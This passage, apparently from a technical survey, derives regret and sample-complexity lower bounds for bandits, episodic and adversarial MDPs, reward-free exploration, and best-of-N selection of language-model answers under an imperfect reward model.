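This is of order √(LAT). A binary tree with 32 leaves has 63 states and gives K = 64, so the regret over 10,000 episodes is at least 137 on some instance.

The adversary can force more regret if every layer offers rewards. Let each of the H layers have S/H states, and let the next state be uniformly random whatever the learner does. Each state is then a separate A-armed bandit that the learner plays about HT/S times, with regret of order √(A · HT/S). Summing over the S states gives total regret of order √(HSAT).

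### What the adversary cannot reach

A bonus affects the lower bound only if some policy can collect it. With A = 3 actions and four moves, a learner can reach at most 81 leaves, so even if the environment contains a million states, the others don't increase the bound.

Random transitions weaken the adversary more gradually. If every policy visits a state with probability p in each episode, the learner makes about pT decisions there, and the adversary can force regret of order √(pAT) by hiding rewards at that state. When p is small, the state is hard to learn about, but it adds little regret because the learner rarely makes mistakes there. For A = 10, T = 10,000 and p = 0.01, the regret is of order 32, compared with 316 for a state visited in every episode.

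### Hiding the transitions instead of the rewards

When the learner doesn't know the kernel either, lower-bound proofs usually keep the rewards fixed and known, and instead vary only the transitions across instances.

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer used this idea in 2010 for a learner that acts continuously instead of in episodes. In their setting, T is the number of steps, and the diameter D is the expected time the fastest policy takes to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect. Osband and Van Roy's *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) works through a two-state version. State 0 gives no reward, and state 1 gives a reward of 1 per step. To keep the numbers simple, suppose the learner leaves either state with probability 1/D per step, except that one hidden action in state 1 lowers this probability by ε.

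With D = 100 and ε = 0.001, always using the hidden action raises the average reward from 0.500 to 0.526. Each use of the hidden action gives only weak evidence, adding about ε²D/2 = 0.00005 to the divergence. The learner spends about half its time in state 1, so it uses each action there about T/(2A) times on average. The total divergence therefore stays bounded if ε is of order √(A/(DT)). The hidden action improves the average reward by about εD/4, so the regret is of order √(DAT). Connecting S/2 copies of the pair, only one of which contains the hidden action, gives regret of order √(DSAT).

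In 2009, Bartlett and Tewari stated a larger bound, of order D√(SAT), for a one-way version of the diameter. Osband and Van Roy found that the proof sketch counts regret twice. A bad decision in state 1 can lose the learner about D in reward, because it may then be stuck in state 0 for about D steps. But the sketch counts this loss at every step, including those the learner spends stuck. If each decision affects D steps of reward, only about T/D such decisions fit into T steps, so the regret is of order D · √(A · T/D) = √(DAT).

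Osband and Van Roy conjectured that √(DSAT) is the true rate. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues, 2024) reports that Boone and Zhang have since found an algorithm that attains this rate up to logarithms, plus a term of order S^(5/2) · T^(9/20). The conjectured rate is therefore correct for long horizons, but the horizon can need to be very long. With S = A = D = 10, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the additional term is larger until T reaches 10^20.

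### Where S, A and H come from

For T episodes of H steps each, replacing D with H and the number of steps with HT in the bound √(DSAT) suggests √(H · SA · HT) = H√(SAT). *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Domingues, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) gives a complete proof. It also proves a bound of order √(H³SAT), which earlier work had only sketched, for transition kernels that may differ between the steps of an episode.

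Their hard family has four parts:

- a waiting state, where the learner starts and may stay for up to W steps
- a known tree with L leaves, which takes d steps to cross
- a good state, which the learner never leaves and which pays 1 per step during the last M = H − W − d steps
- a bad state, which the learner never leaves and which pays nothing.

From a leaf, every action leads to the good state with probability ½ and otherwise to the bad state, except that one hidden combination of step, leaf and action leads to the good state with probability ½ + ε. Rewards start only after the last possible arrival in either state, so the learner loses no reward by waiting.

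The divergence decomposition carries over to MDPs. If two instances P and Q have the same rewards but different kernels p and p′, the divergence between their histories is

sum over h, s and a of E_P[N_h(s, a)] · KL(p_h(· | s, a), p′_h(· | s, a)),

where N_h(s, a) is the number of episodes in which the learner takes action a in state s at step h. Here only the hidden combination contributes. The learner crosses the tree once per episode, so the counts of all combinations again add up to T. The problem is therefore a bandit with K = WLA arms in which each success pays M instead of 1, and the regret is at least

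M · (1 − 1/K)² · √(KT)/(4√2).

Domingues and colleagues set W = H/3 and assume that d is at most H/3 and T at least HSA. This gives a regret of at least √(H³SAT)/(48√6). Each factor has its own source:

- √S comes from the leaves, which make up at least a quarter of the states.
- √A comes from the actions at each leaf.
- H comes from the stakes, since a single transition decides the rewards of at least H/3 steps.
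- The additional √H comes from timing, since the learner must also find out when to arrive at the leaf.

For example, with A = 2, H = 30 and a tree with 16 leaves, there are 34 states. With W = 10, there are 320 combinations, and each success gives a reward of 15. Over 100,000 episodes, the regret is at least about 14,900. If the kernel must be the same at every step, the learner starts at the root instead of a waiting state. Only 32 combinations remain and each success gives a reward of 25, so the bound falls to about 7,400.

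Papers give both √(H³SAT) and H√(SAT) as the lower bound, partly because they count states differently. If the kernel can change between steps, the same state at steps 3 and 7 behaves like two different states. Counting each state once per step gives HS states, and replacing S with HS in H√(SAT) gives √(H³SAT).

The number of states the learner can reach also limits this construction. If H is too short for the learner to cross a tree with S states, the proof uses a smaller tree, and min(S, A^(H/3 − 2)) replaces S in the bound. With A = 4 and H = 12, the bound counts at most 16 states.

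The same family also gives a lower bound on the number of episodes needed to find a good policy. If ε is at most H/24 and δ is at most 1/16, then on some instance a learner needs at least H³SA · ln(1/δ)/(3456ε²) episodes on average to find a policy within ε of the best value with probability 1 − δ. In the example with 34 states, this bound is about 2,400 episodes when ε = 1 and δ = 0.01.

### Losses that change on a fixed kernel

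In an adversarial MDP, the transition kernel stays fixed, but the adversary chooses a new loss function for each episode. After the episode, the learner sees the whole loss function under full information, but only the losses of the state-action pairs it visited under bandit feedback. From here on, S is the total number of states across all layers.

A policy's expected loss is linear in its occupancy measure, so a learner that knows the transition kernel can choose policies by online linear optimization over the set of possible occupancy measures. Zimin and Neu's 2013 algorithm, O-REPS, does this.

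*Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Bandit Feedback and Unknown Transition* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to an unknown kernel under bandit feedback. It also restated the earlier rates in a common notation, since papers count S and T differently. The table follows that account and omits constants and logarithms. The last column is for H = 10, S = 100, A = 5 and a million episodes, where regret cannot exceed 10 million.

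| Kernel | Feedback | Result | Rate | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Full information | Zimin and Neu, 2013 | H√T | 10,000 |
| Known | Bandit | Zimin and Neu, 2013 | √(HSAT) | 71,000 |
| Unknown | Full information | Rosenberg and Mansour, 2019 | HS√(AT) | 2,240,000 |
| Unknown | Bandit | Rosenberg and Mansour, 2019 | H^(3/2) · S · A^(1/4) · T^(3/4) | above the maximum |
| Unknown | Bandit | Jin and colleagues | HS√(AT) | 2,240,000 |
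| Unknown | Either | Lower bound | H√(SAT) | 224,000 |

Both of Zimin and Neu's rates are optimal up to logarithmic factors. For an unknown kernel, the upper and lower bounds still differed by a factor of √S.

Estimating losses is part of the difficulty. With a known kernel, a learner can divide each observed loss by the probability of visiting that state and action, which gives an unbiased estimate. Without the kernel, it doesn't know this probability, so Jin and colleagues divide by the largest visiting probability among all kernels consistent with the data. If the true probability is 0.10 and the largest plausible one is 0.12, the estimate averages 83% of the true loss. Such underestimates encourage exploration, but their bias adds to the regret bound.

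The gap also comes from predicting future losses. After n visits to a state and action with m possible next states, the estimated distribution over next states has a total variation error of order √(m/n). If the learner needed only the average of one fixed function over the next states, the error would be of order 1/√n times the function's range. With 100 next states, 10,000 visits and a function with range 1, these errors are about 0.1 and 0.01. When losses change in every episode, the function to be averaged changes too, and it depends on the data through the learner's policy. The older proofs therefore bounded the error of the whole distribution.

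Tiapkin, Chzhen and Stoltz (2024), in *Narrowing the Gap between Adversarial and Stochastic MDPs via Policy Optimization*, removed the extra √S under full information, but their bound has a higher power of H. *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs* (2026) removed the √S under bandit feedback, with a rate of H^(5/2) · √(SAT). In November 2026, two papers closed the gap by attaining H√(SAT) up to logarithms under bandit feedback. Li and Tsuchiya (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Adversarial MDPs with Unknown Transitions*, prove this bound with high probability, and Zhang (2026), in *B²OMD*, proves it in expectation.

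Both algorithms correct for errors in the estimated kernel while they learn, by adding an estimate of the resulting loss to the losses they minimise. Zhang's algorithm plays the same policy for a block of episodes to compute this correction. The remaining error is of the order of a squared Hellinger distance, which shrinks like m/n instead of √(m/n), so its sum over N visits grows like m · ln N instead of √(mN). With the correction, Li and Tsuchiya's algorithm needs to estimate each transition probability only once, to a fixed relative accuracy. It also spreads each observed loss over later episodes and uses new visits to decide how much weight the loss should still get, so it never has to divide by an unknown probability.

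These results determine the rate only when the number of episodes is large. Li and Tsuchiya's bound has an additional term of order H²S³A² · max(SA, H²), which is about 10^12 for the values in the table. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their bound falls below the trivial bound HT only after about 10^11 episodes, and below Jin and colleagues' bound only after more than 10^17.

When the kernel is unknown, changing the losses or hiding them does not raise the regret rate. Zhang points out that the instances behind the lower bound share one fixed loss function and differ only in their transitions, so the bound also holds under full information. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) states the same fact as a theorem, with fixed losses. When the kernel is known, hiding the losses does raise the rate, from H√T to √(HSAT).

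### Kernels that change too

The problem becomes far harder if the adversary can also choose a new kernel for each episode. In this setting, S and A count the states and actions of a single layer. Earlier algorithms estimated an average kernel, and their regret bounds included a term for the total change in the kernel. That term is proportional to T if the kernel keeps changing.

Averaging the transition kernels across episodes can lose information the learner needs. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two kernels that alternate over five episodes. The learner can tell from an early state which kernel is in use, but the state where it takes the decisive action looks the same under both. The best policy that uses only the current state has an average loss of 2/5, while a policy that remembers the earlier state has zero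 loss. The comparison must therefore include policies that depend on the whole history of the episode, and there are far more of these than policies that use only the current state.

A simple adversary shows why regret grows exponentially in H. Before each episode, it draws a random sequence of H states and chooses a kernel that moves the learner through this sequence regardless of the learner's actions. Only the last action affects the loss, which is 0 with probability ½ + ε for one action and ½ for the others. The best action depends on the entire sequence, so the learner faces S^H separate bandits with A arms and about T/S^H episodes each. Its regret is therefore of order √(S^H · AT).

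Another adversary makes the regret exponential in the number of steps H, even with two states per layer. Only one sequence of H actions improves the chance of a low loss. The two states record whether the learner has followed this sequence so far, but the adversary swaps their labels at random in every layer and every episode. The labels therefore look like random bits to the learner, which has to try whole sequences of actions. Its regret is of order √(A^H · T).

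Wang and colleagues state a lower bound that combines the two effects,

√((SA)^H · T)/128, for T > 4(SA)^H · log T.

An earlier bound from 2021 was of order √(2^H · T). In the new construction, the adversary fixes a secret policy, then draws each episode's kernel so that the states look random whatever the learner does. The final loss is slightly more likely to be 0 if every action agreed with that policy.

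For each of the S^H sequences of states, the proof considers two candidates for the right last action. Deciding between them is a composite hypothesis test because each candidate leaves open which actions are right after the other sequences. The learner must therefore distinguish two mixtures of many instances instead of two single distributions. Adding up these tests by Assouad's method gives a bound of order √(S^H · T). To gain the factor A^H, the adversary also draws the secret policy's other actions from a list of A^H/2 base policies, and the proof bounds the divergence between the resulting mixtures.

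This last step has a gap, because the same base policy applies to every sequence of states and the learner can pool its evidence across them. It can treat the base policies as arms, choosing at random between the two candidates for the last action, and find the right policy in about A^H/ε² episodes. It then needs about S^H/ε² more episodes to decide between the candidates for every sequence. Up to logarithms, the regret on this family is therefore at most of order √((S^H + A^H) · T), which is well below the stated bound when S^H and A^H are both large. The stated rate might still be provable with a different family.

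The upper bound doesn't depend on this step. Wang and colleagues' algorithm, AD-FTRL, attains √((SA)^H · T) up to logarithms and factors of H without estimating a kernel. It keeps a loss estimate for every possible trajectory and divides each observed loss by the probability that its policy gave to the actions taken.

The following values give the number of episodes before the average regret can fall to a tenth of its maximum when S = 5 and A = 2, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

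| H | Fixed unknown kernel | Changing kernel, from the lower bound √(S^H · AT) | Changing kernel, from the upper bound √((SA)^H · T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 625,000 | 10 million |
| 10 | 10,000 | 2 billion | 10^12 |
| 20 | 20,000 | 2 × 10^16 | 10^22 |

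## What if the reward function is chosen after learning has ended?

In an adversarial MDP, the losses change while the learner plays, so the learner can still adapt to them. If the adversary picks the reward function only after learning has ended, the learner can no longer adapt, and its data must be good enough for any reward function the adversary might pick. For example, a robot may have to explore a building before anyone decides what it should fetch. A program that picks among a language model's answers has a similar problem, because it relies on a reward model that has already been trained and may be wrong about the answers that matter.

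### Exploring without rewards

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) splits the problem into two phases. The learner first plays episodes in an MDP with an unknown transition kernel, and sees states but no rewards. Then the adversary announces a reward function, and the learner must use its data to compute a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best. It must succeed for all reward functions at once with a fixed probability, such as ½. This guarantee is useful to engineers who adjust a reward function by trial and error, since they would otherwise need new data after every adjustment. The first phase has no rewards and therefore no regret, so the bounds are on the number of episodes.

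If the kernel is the same at every step, a learner that knows the reward function in advance needs about H²SA/ε² episodes, up to constants and logarithms. Jin and colleagues prove that a learner that doesn't know the reward function in advance needs at least on the order of H²S²A/ε² episodes for small ε, which is about 100 times as many when there are 100 states.

The extra factor arises because, as in adversarial MDPs with an unknown kernel, a whole next-state distribution is harder to estimate than one average. With m possible next states, the total variation error of the estimated distribution is about √m times the error of a single average, so the same accuracy takes about m times as many visits. An adversary who chooses the reward after learning can assign 1 to the next states whose probability the learner has underestimated and 0 to the others. The error in expected reward then equals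 the total variation error.

### One state with many successors

The building block of the lower bound has a single state with unknown transitions. Each action leads from this state to one of m final states, where the learner stays. For every action, the adversary secretly picks half of the final states and gives each of them probability (1 + η)/m and each of the others probability (1 − η)/m. Rewards depend only on the final state.

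Suppose m = 100 and η = 0.1, so the probabilities are 0.011 and 0.009. If it were known in advance which 50 final states carry reward, the learner would only have to test whether an action leads to them with probability 0.55 or 0.50. A sequential test with an error probability of 0.01 needs about 900 trials. But there are about 10²⁹ possible choices of the half that an action favours. Each trial adds about 0.005 to the divergence from the uniform distribution, so by Fano's inequality the learner needs at least 6,500 trials to identify an action's pattern with probability ½.

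A good planner doesn't have to identify the pattern exactly, and it returns policies instead of estimated probabilities. The proof therefore has to recover the pattern from the policies. It starts with a collection of patterns in which any two agree on between 45% and 55% of the final states. The size of such a collection can grow exponentially in m, although with the proof's constants it is useful only for m above about 3,000. Write a pattern v as a list of 1s and −1s. To test whether action a has pattern v, the adversary announces the reward

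½ + v(s)/3 + w(s)/6

in final state s, where w is a candidate pattern for another action b.

- If a has pattern v, its expected reward is about ½ + η/3, and no other action gets more than about ½ + η/6.
- If a has a different pattern, its expected reward is only about ½. When w is the true pattern of b, action b gets about ½ + η/6.

A policy within η/24 of the best must therefore pick a with probability above ½ for every w in the first case, and below ½ for some w in the second. The term with w is needed because without it all actions could be about equally good in the second case, and the learner could pick a without making a mistake.

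Together, the policies for all these reward functions reveal every action's pattern. The logarithm of the number of patterns is proportional to m, and each trial adds at most η² to the divergence, so every action needs order m/η² trials. Trials of one action provide no information about another, so the A actions need order mA/η² trials in total.

### Why the cost grows with S²

Jin and colleagues place n copies of this state at the leaves of a binary tree with known, deterministic transitions. All the leaves lead to the same 2n final states, but each leaf has its own hidden patterns. The MDP has fewer than 4n states, so the numbers of leaves and final states are both proportional to S.

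The adversary can test any leaf by adding a reward of 1 for reaching it to the rewards in the final states. Since every leaf leads to the final states with nearly equal probabilities, the expected later rewards are almost the same from all of them. A good policy must therefore go to the leaf with the added reward and choose a good action there. The learner doesn't know which leaf the adversary will test, so it has to learn the patterns at all of them. Each episode passes through only one leaf, so the numbers of episodes needed for the n copies add up to order n · nA/η².

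The learner also stays in its final state for at least H/2 steps and collects the reward there at every step. A small error in choosing an action therefore reduces the total reward by about H times as much as it would over a single step. To keep the total loss below ε, the learner must detect an η of order ε/H, which gives the lower bound of order H²S²A/ε².

Earlier lower bounds contain one factor of S because the learner must learn about transitions from many states. Here a second factor of S comes from the number of states each transition can lead to.

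Jin and colleagues also give an algorithm that needs order H⁵S²A/ε² episodes for small ε, up to logarithmic factors, which matches the lower bound's dependence on S and A. For each state and step, the algorithm sets the reward to 1 for arriving there and 0 for everything else, then uses an ordinary reinforcement-learning method to find policies that arrive there often. It then explores with a random mixture of these policies. States that no policy reaches with probability above ε/(2SH²) have a negligible effect on the total reward. The mixture reaches each remaining state and takes each action there with probability at least 1/(2SAH) times the highest that any policy can achieve.

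### Transitions that vary with the step

The instances above use the same transition kernel at every step. Ridel and Cohen (2026) prove in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* that if the kernel may differ between steps, the learner needs at least order H³S²A/ε² episodes. Li, Yan, Chen and Fan had conjectured this in 2024. The bound is tight up to logarithmic factors, because an algorithm that Ménard and colleagues published in 2021 attains it.

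The extra factor of H comes from letting the learner wait at the root of the tree, much like the waiting state of Domingues and colleagues. The learner can enter the tree at any of the first H/4 steps and reaches a leaf a fixed number of steps later. Each leaf has separate hidden patterns for every possible arrival time. Each episode gives information about only one leaf at one arrival time, so the learner must solve about nH/4 separate problems instead of n.

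The reward function must also make the arrival time matter. The adversary picks a step h′ and a leaf, and gives a reward of 1 for each step of waiting before h′, 1 for leaving in the right direction at h′, and 1 for reaching the chosen leaf on time. Any policy that leaves earlier or later loses at least one of these rewards. Ridel and Cohen show that a policy within ε ≤ 1/5 of the best must leave correctly at step h′ with probability at least 1 − ε. Most of the episode remains at that point, so an error at the leaf loses as much reward as before, up to a constant.

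The following numbers of episodes are for S = 100, A = 5, H = 10 and ε = 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Transition kernel | One reward function, known in advance | Any reward function, announced afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Same at every step | H²SA/ε² = 50 billion | H²S²A/ε² = 5 trillion |
| May differ between steps | H³SA/ε² = 500 billion | H³S²A/ε² = 50 trillion |

### A short list of possible rewards

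The adversary needs a very large set of reward functions to choose from in order to force the extra factor of S. In reward-agnostic exploration, the reward function comes from a list that the learner knows in advance, and the length of the list is polynomial in S, A and H. For each state and action, the learner needs to estimate only one average per reward function on the list. Estimating N averages accurately at the same time takes an amount of data that grows only like ln(N/δ), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. With δ = 0.01, a million reward functions need only about four times as much data as one. In the reward-free lower bound, by contrast, the number of reward functions is exponential in S, so its logarithm is proportional to S.

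For a short list, the rate therefore stays at H³SA/ε² up to logarithms, even if the kernel differs between steps. Li and co-authors proved this in 2024, but their guarantee has an extra term of order H⁶S⁴A⁴/ε. With the values in the table, this term is larger than the main one until ε falls below about 10⁻¹¹. Ridel and Cohen reduce it to H⁴S²A/ε, so the main term is larger once ε falls below 0.001.

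They achieve this with an algorithm for adversarial MDPs. In each episode, the learner gives every state-action pair an artificial reward of 1/(c + number of past visits), where c is a constant, so it favours pairs it has seldom visited. These rewards change between episodes, which such algorithms can handle. A single run therefore replaces the many separate searches of earlier methods and reuses data from all episodes.

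### Choosing among a language model's answers

In best-of-N sampling, a program draws N answers to the same prompt from a language model, scores each with a reward model, and returns the highest-scoring one. The reward model is usually a neural network trained to predict how good people would find an answer. Its score r̂(y) for an answer y can differ from the true reward r(y), which the program has no access to.

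Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how well any algorithm can choose under these conditions. For a fixed prompt, the language model is a base policy π₀ that gives answer y with probability π₀(y). The algorithm may draw as many answers as it likes and see their probabilities and scores. The adversary knows the algorithm and picks both r and r̂, but the mean squared error of the reward model is limited to

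ε_RM² = E[(r̂(y) − r(y))²], where y comes from the base policy.

The bound compares the algorithm with a policy π* that gives good answers. Its coverage coefficient is

C(π*) = E[π*(y)/π₀(y)], where y comes from π*.

The coefficient is 1 if π* equals the base policy. It is 100 if π* always gives one particular answer that the base policy gives 1% of the time. A high value means the base policy covers the good answers poorly.

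Huang and colleagues prove the following for every prompt, base policy and algorithm. Let C be any number from 16 up to the largest coverage coefficient that any policy can have relative to π₀. Then there are a true reward, a reward model with mean squared error ε_RM² and a comparison policy π* with C(π*) ≤ C for which

J(π*) − J(algorithm) ≥ ¼ · √(C · ε_RM²),

where J is the expected true reward. With C = 100 and a root-mean-square error of 0.05, the algorithm loses at least 0.125.

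A change of measure explains the form of this bound. For any policy π, the average error of the scores on its answers is

E_π[|r̂ − r|] = E_π₀[(π/π₀) · |r̂ − r|] ≤ √(C(π) · ε_RM²).

The last step follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, because the average of (π/π₀)² under the base policy equals C(π). The reward model's average error under a policy with coverage coefficient C is therefore at most √C · ε_RM, and the lower bound is a quarter of this upper bound.

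### A hundred tied answers

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) use the following construction for lower bounds of this kind. The reward model gives a set of answers the same score, and the adversary puts the true reward on answers that the algorithm rarely returns.

Suppose the base policy gives each of 100 answers with probability 0.01, and the reward model scores all of them 0. The algorithm's probabilities of returning the 100 answers add up to at most 1, so there is at least one answer that it returns with probability at most 0.01. The adversary gives that answer a true reward of 1 and leaves the others at 0. A policy that always gives the good answer has an expected reward of 1, while the algorithm's is at most 0.01. The reward model is right about 99 of the 100 answers, so its mean squared error is 0.01. The coverage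 coefficient is 100, and the general bound guarantees a loss of at least 0.25, while the actual loss is at least 0.99.

The true reward affects neither the draws nor the scores, so the algorithm's data have the same distribution whichever answer is good. The KL divergence between any two of the 100 instances is therefore zero, and the proof needs only a counting argument. In a bandit or an unknown MDP, more data eventually distinguish the instances, but here no number of draws gives any information about which answer is good. As with K arms, an adversary who doesn't know the algorithm can pick the good answer at random and force the same loss on average.

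The theorem of Sriraman and Block concerns a different measure of success, the win rate, which is the probability that a policy's answer is better than a fresh answer from the base policy, with a tie counting as half a win. They measure the reward model's error by how often it is wrong about which of two answers from the base policy is better. This pairwise error, ε_pw, counts half an error when only one of r̂ and r rates the two answers equally. In the example, the pairwise error is 0.0099. The comparison policy has a win rate of 0.995, and the algorithm's is at most 0.5.

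The theorem assumes that no single answer has positive probability under the base policy, an idealisation of long texts with very many possible wordings. The adversary must therefore reward a set of answers instead of a single one. Some set of answers makes up at least half of the base policy's output, and the algorithm is at most twice as likely as the base policy to return an answer from any part of that set. The adversary places the reward on a small part of it.

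If rewards can be arbitrarily large, a small pairwise error does not limit the loss in expected reward, because comparisons between answers show which is better but not by how much. The proof reverses the placement and rewards all the tied answers except the algorithm's favourites. Suppose 100 answers tie for the highest score, and each has probability 0.005 under the base policy. If the algorithm always returns one of them, it must return at least one particular answer, its favourite, with probability at least 0.01. The adversary gives the other 99 a true reward of c and every other answer, including the favourite, a reward of 0. The algorithm then loses at least c/100 compared with a policy that always returns one of the other 99. The pairwise error is only about 0.005 for every c, but with c = 1,000 the loss is at least 10.

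### Which assumptions restore good performance

A good guarantee for expected reward requires a small mean squared error and a comparison policy that the base policy covers well. If the root-mean-square error in the first example were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the adversary could hide a reward of at most 0.1 in the good answer, so the loss could not exceed 0.1.

Best-of-N sampling doesn't make full use of these assumptions. It returns any given answer at most N times as often as the base policy does, so its own coverage coefficient is at most N and the reward model misjudges it by at most √N · ε_RM. A larger N makes it more likely that a good answer is among the draws, but also that the highest score is a mistake. The second effect is known as reward hacking. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Huang and colleagues bound the loss, up to constants and logarithms, by

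C(π*)/N + √N · ε_RM.

The values below are for C(π*) = 100 and ε_RM = 0.001.

| Answers drawn, N | Loss from too few draws | Loss from wrong scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| 2,000 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 20,000 | 0.005 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 200,000 | 0.0005 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

With the best N, the bound is proportional to ε_RM^(2/3), and Huang and colleagues show that best-of-N can't do better in general. Their lower bound for all algorithms is proportional to ε_RM, which is much smaller when the reward model is accurate. They close the gap with an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism. It sets a threshold λ and returns each answer with probability proportional to

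π₀(y) · max(r̂(y) − λ, 0).

An answer's weight grows only linearly with its score, so a few rare answers with high scores can't dominate the choice. The expected loss is of order √(C(π*) · ε_RM²), which matches the lower bound up to a constant. In the example, the loss is about 0.01, and reaching it takes about 10,000 draws, ignoring constants and logarithms. Further draws only make the algorithm follow its intended distribution more closely, so the guarantee does not get worse as N grows.

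Best-of-N also attains the right rate, up to a logarithmic factor, under a stronger coverage assumption. The assumption is that no answer is more than a fixed number of times as likely under π* as under the base policy. If that number is 100 in the example, about 700 draws reduce the loss to about 0.03. For long texts, the maximum ratio can be exponentially large even when the average ratio C(π*) is small.

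For win rates, Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-N with a suitable N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. They describe coverage by the excess mass E_M, the part of π*'s probability that exceeds M times the base policy's. The loss in win rate is at most of order

(M + N) · ε_pw + E_M + exp(−N/M)

for every M > 0. On some instance, every algorithm loses at least a constant times the smallest value of M · ε_pw + E_M over all M ≥ 1. Best-of-N does better by this measure because a very large reward on a few rare answers can change the expected reward greatly but hardly affects the win rate. When every answer is simply right or wrong, the two measures agree up to a constant factor, so best-of-N is also nearly optimal for expected reward.

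The number of draws matters even with a perfect reward model. If only 1% of the base policy's answers are good, any algorithm that returns one of its draws needs about 230 of them to keep its loss in win rate below 0.05.

Too many draws still lead to reward hacking under this measure. Sriraman and Block avoid it by returning a random answer from the best-scoring N/M draws instead of the single best one. With M = 100 and N = 10,000, the algorithm picks at random from the top 100. If the pairwise error ε_pw is 0.0001 and the comparison policy has no excess mass at M = 100, the bound on the loss is about 0.01, up to a constant. The bound for ordinary best-of-N is useless at the same N because it contains the term N · ε_pw, which equals 1.

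Huang and colleagues also tested the methods on grade-school mathematics problems. As N grew, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell, while the accuracy of InferenceTimePessimism did not fall. Sriraman and Block note that in those experiments a well-tuned best-of-N mostly beat the more complicated method, either in accuracy or in the number of draws needed. But the right N depends on the reward model's error and on coverage, which can differ from prompt to prompt and are usually unknown. The two methods that avoid reward hacking make it safe to draw more answers, but each still has a parameter whose best value depends on the same unknown quantities.

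## What can be proved about one given problem instead of the worst one?

The √(KT) bound for K arms describes the hardest instance at each horizon, and most instances are easier. If two coins land heads with probabilities 0.5 and 0.6, a good learner soon settles on the better coin, and its regret grows only like ln T. A lower bound for this pair of coins would show whether any algorithm can do better.

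A lower bound for one given problem can't cover every algorithm, because an algorithm that always pulls arm 3 has zero regret when arm 3 is the best. The theorem has to exclude algorithms that do well on one problem only because they ignore the others.

### Consistent algorithms

An algorithm is consistent on a class of instances if its regret on every instance in the class grows more slowly than any positive power of T, meaning that regret/T^η tends to zero for every η > 0. UCB1 is consistent because its regret is of order ln T on every instance. An algorithm that always pulls arm 3 is inconsistent because its regret is proportional to T whenever another arm is better. An algorithm that explores for √T rounds regardless of what it observes is also inconsistent.

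The resulting bound is for a single instance, but it depends on the whole class because the algorithm must satisfy the condition on every instance in the class.

### The Lai–Robbins bound

Kaufmann and colleagues give a short proof of the Lai–Robbins bound. It uses their stopping-time inequality, with the stopping time set to T.

1. In the instance P, arm 1 is the only best arm and arm 2 is an inferior one. In the instance Q, the mean of arm 2 is slightly above that of arm 1, and everything else is the same.
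2. Let E be the event that the learner pulls arm 1 in at most T − √T rounds. Under P, this requires at least √T pulls of inferior arms. A consistent learner makes far fewer than that on average, so by Markov's inequality P(E) tends to zero.
3. Under Q, arm 1 is inferior, and the learner's average number of pulls of arm 1 grows more slowly than T^η for every η > 0. If E doesn't happen, the learner pulls arm 1 more than T − √T times. By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most about T^(η−1).
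4. The stopping-time inequality gives E_P[N_2] · KL(P_2, Q_2) ≥ kl(P(E), Q(E)). Since P(E) is close to 0 and Q(E) is close to 1, the right-hand side is about ln(1/(1 − Q(E))), which is at least (1 − η) · ln T.
5. The number η can be as small as one likes, and the new mean of arm 2 can be as close as one likes to that of arm 1. For Bernoulli or Gaussian rewards, the learner therefore needs at least about ln T/KL(P_2, P_1) pulls of arm 2 when T is large.

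Weighting these pull counts by the gaps shows that the regret is at least about

ln T · (sum over inferior arms a of gap(a)/KL(P_a, P_best)).

The logarithm appears because the regret would be proportional to T if arm 2 were in fact the best and the learner gave up on it. To keep the regret small, the learner must limit the probability of this mistake to about 1/T, which takes a total divergence of ln T.

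For coins with probabilities 0.5 and 0.6, the divergence is 0.0204 per pull. The learner needs about 49 · ln T pulls of the worse coin, so the regret is at least about 4.9 · ln T. Over a million rounds, that is 677 pulls and a regret of 68. Algorithms such as KL-UCB and Thompson sampling attain this constant for Bernoulli rewards, so the bound is tight.

For more general classes of rewards, Burnetas and Katehakis showed in 1996 that KL(P_a, P_best) is replaced by the smallest KL divergence from P_a to any distribution in the class with a higher mean than the best arm. The lower bound is zero if no such distribution exists. For example, if one coin always lands heads, no coin can have a higher mean.

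### Why this doesn't contradict the √T rate

The Lai–Robbins bound holds once T is large enough, and how large depends on the instance. The following values are for two coins, one with probability 0.5 and one slightly better. The largest possible regret is T times the gap between their probabilities.

| Gap | 1/KL · gap · ln T for T = 10,000 | Largest possible regret for T = 10,000 | Horizon where the two are equal |
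|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45 | 1,000 | 275 |
| 0.01 | 460 | 100 | 55,000 |
| 0.001 | 4,605 | 10 | 8 million |

With a gap of 0.001, the logarithmic formula exceeds the largest possible regret until about round 8 million, so it can't describe the regret before then. With the minimax gap of about 1/√T, the formula exceeds the largest possible regret at every horizon beyond about a dozen rounds, so it doesn't apply to the minimax instances at those horizons.

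One algorithm can be optimal both on each given problem and in the worst case. In 2022, Garivier and co-authors published KL-UCB-Switch, which attains the Lai–Robbins constant on every instance and has worst-case regret of order √(KT).

### When the arms are related

In many problems, pulling one arm also gives information about the others. Graves and Lai extended the bound to such problems in 1997. An instance Q is confusing for P if the best arms of P have the same reward distributions under both instances but are no longer the best under Q. Only confusing instances force the learner to explore. The learner pulls a best arm in nearly every round, and those pulls alone can rule out any instance in which that arm has a different reward distribution.

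Suppose the learner pulls each inferior arm a about c(a) · ln T times. The regret is then at least about ln T times the solution of

minimise the sum over a of c(a) · gap(a),

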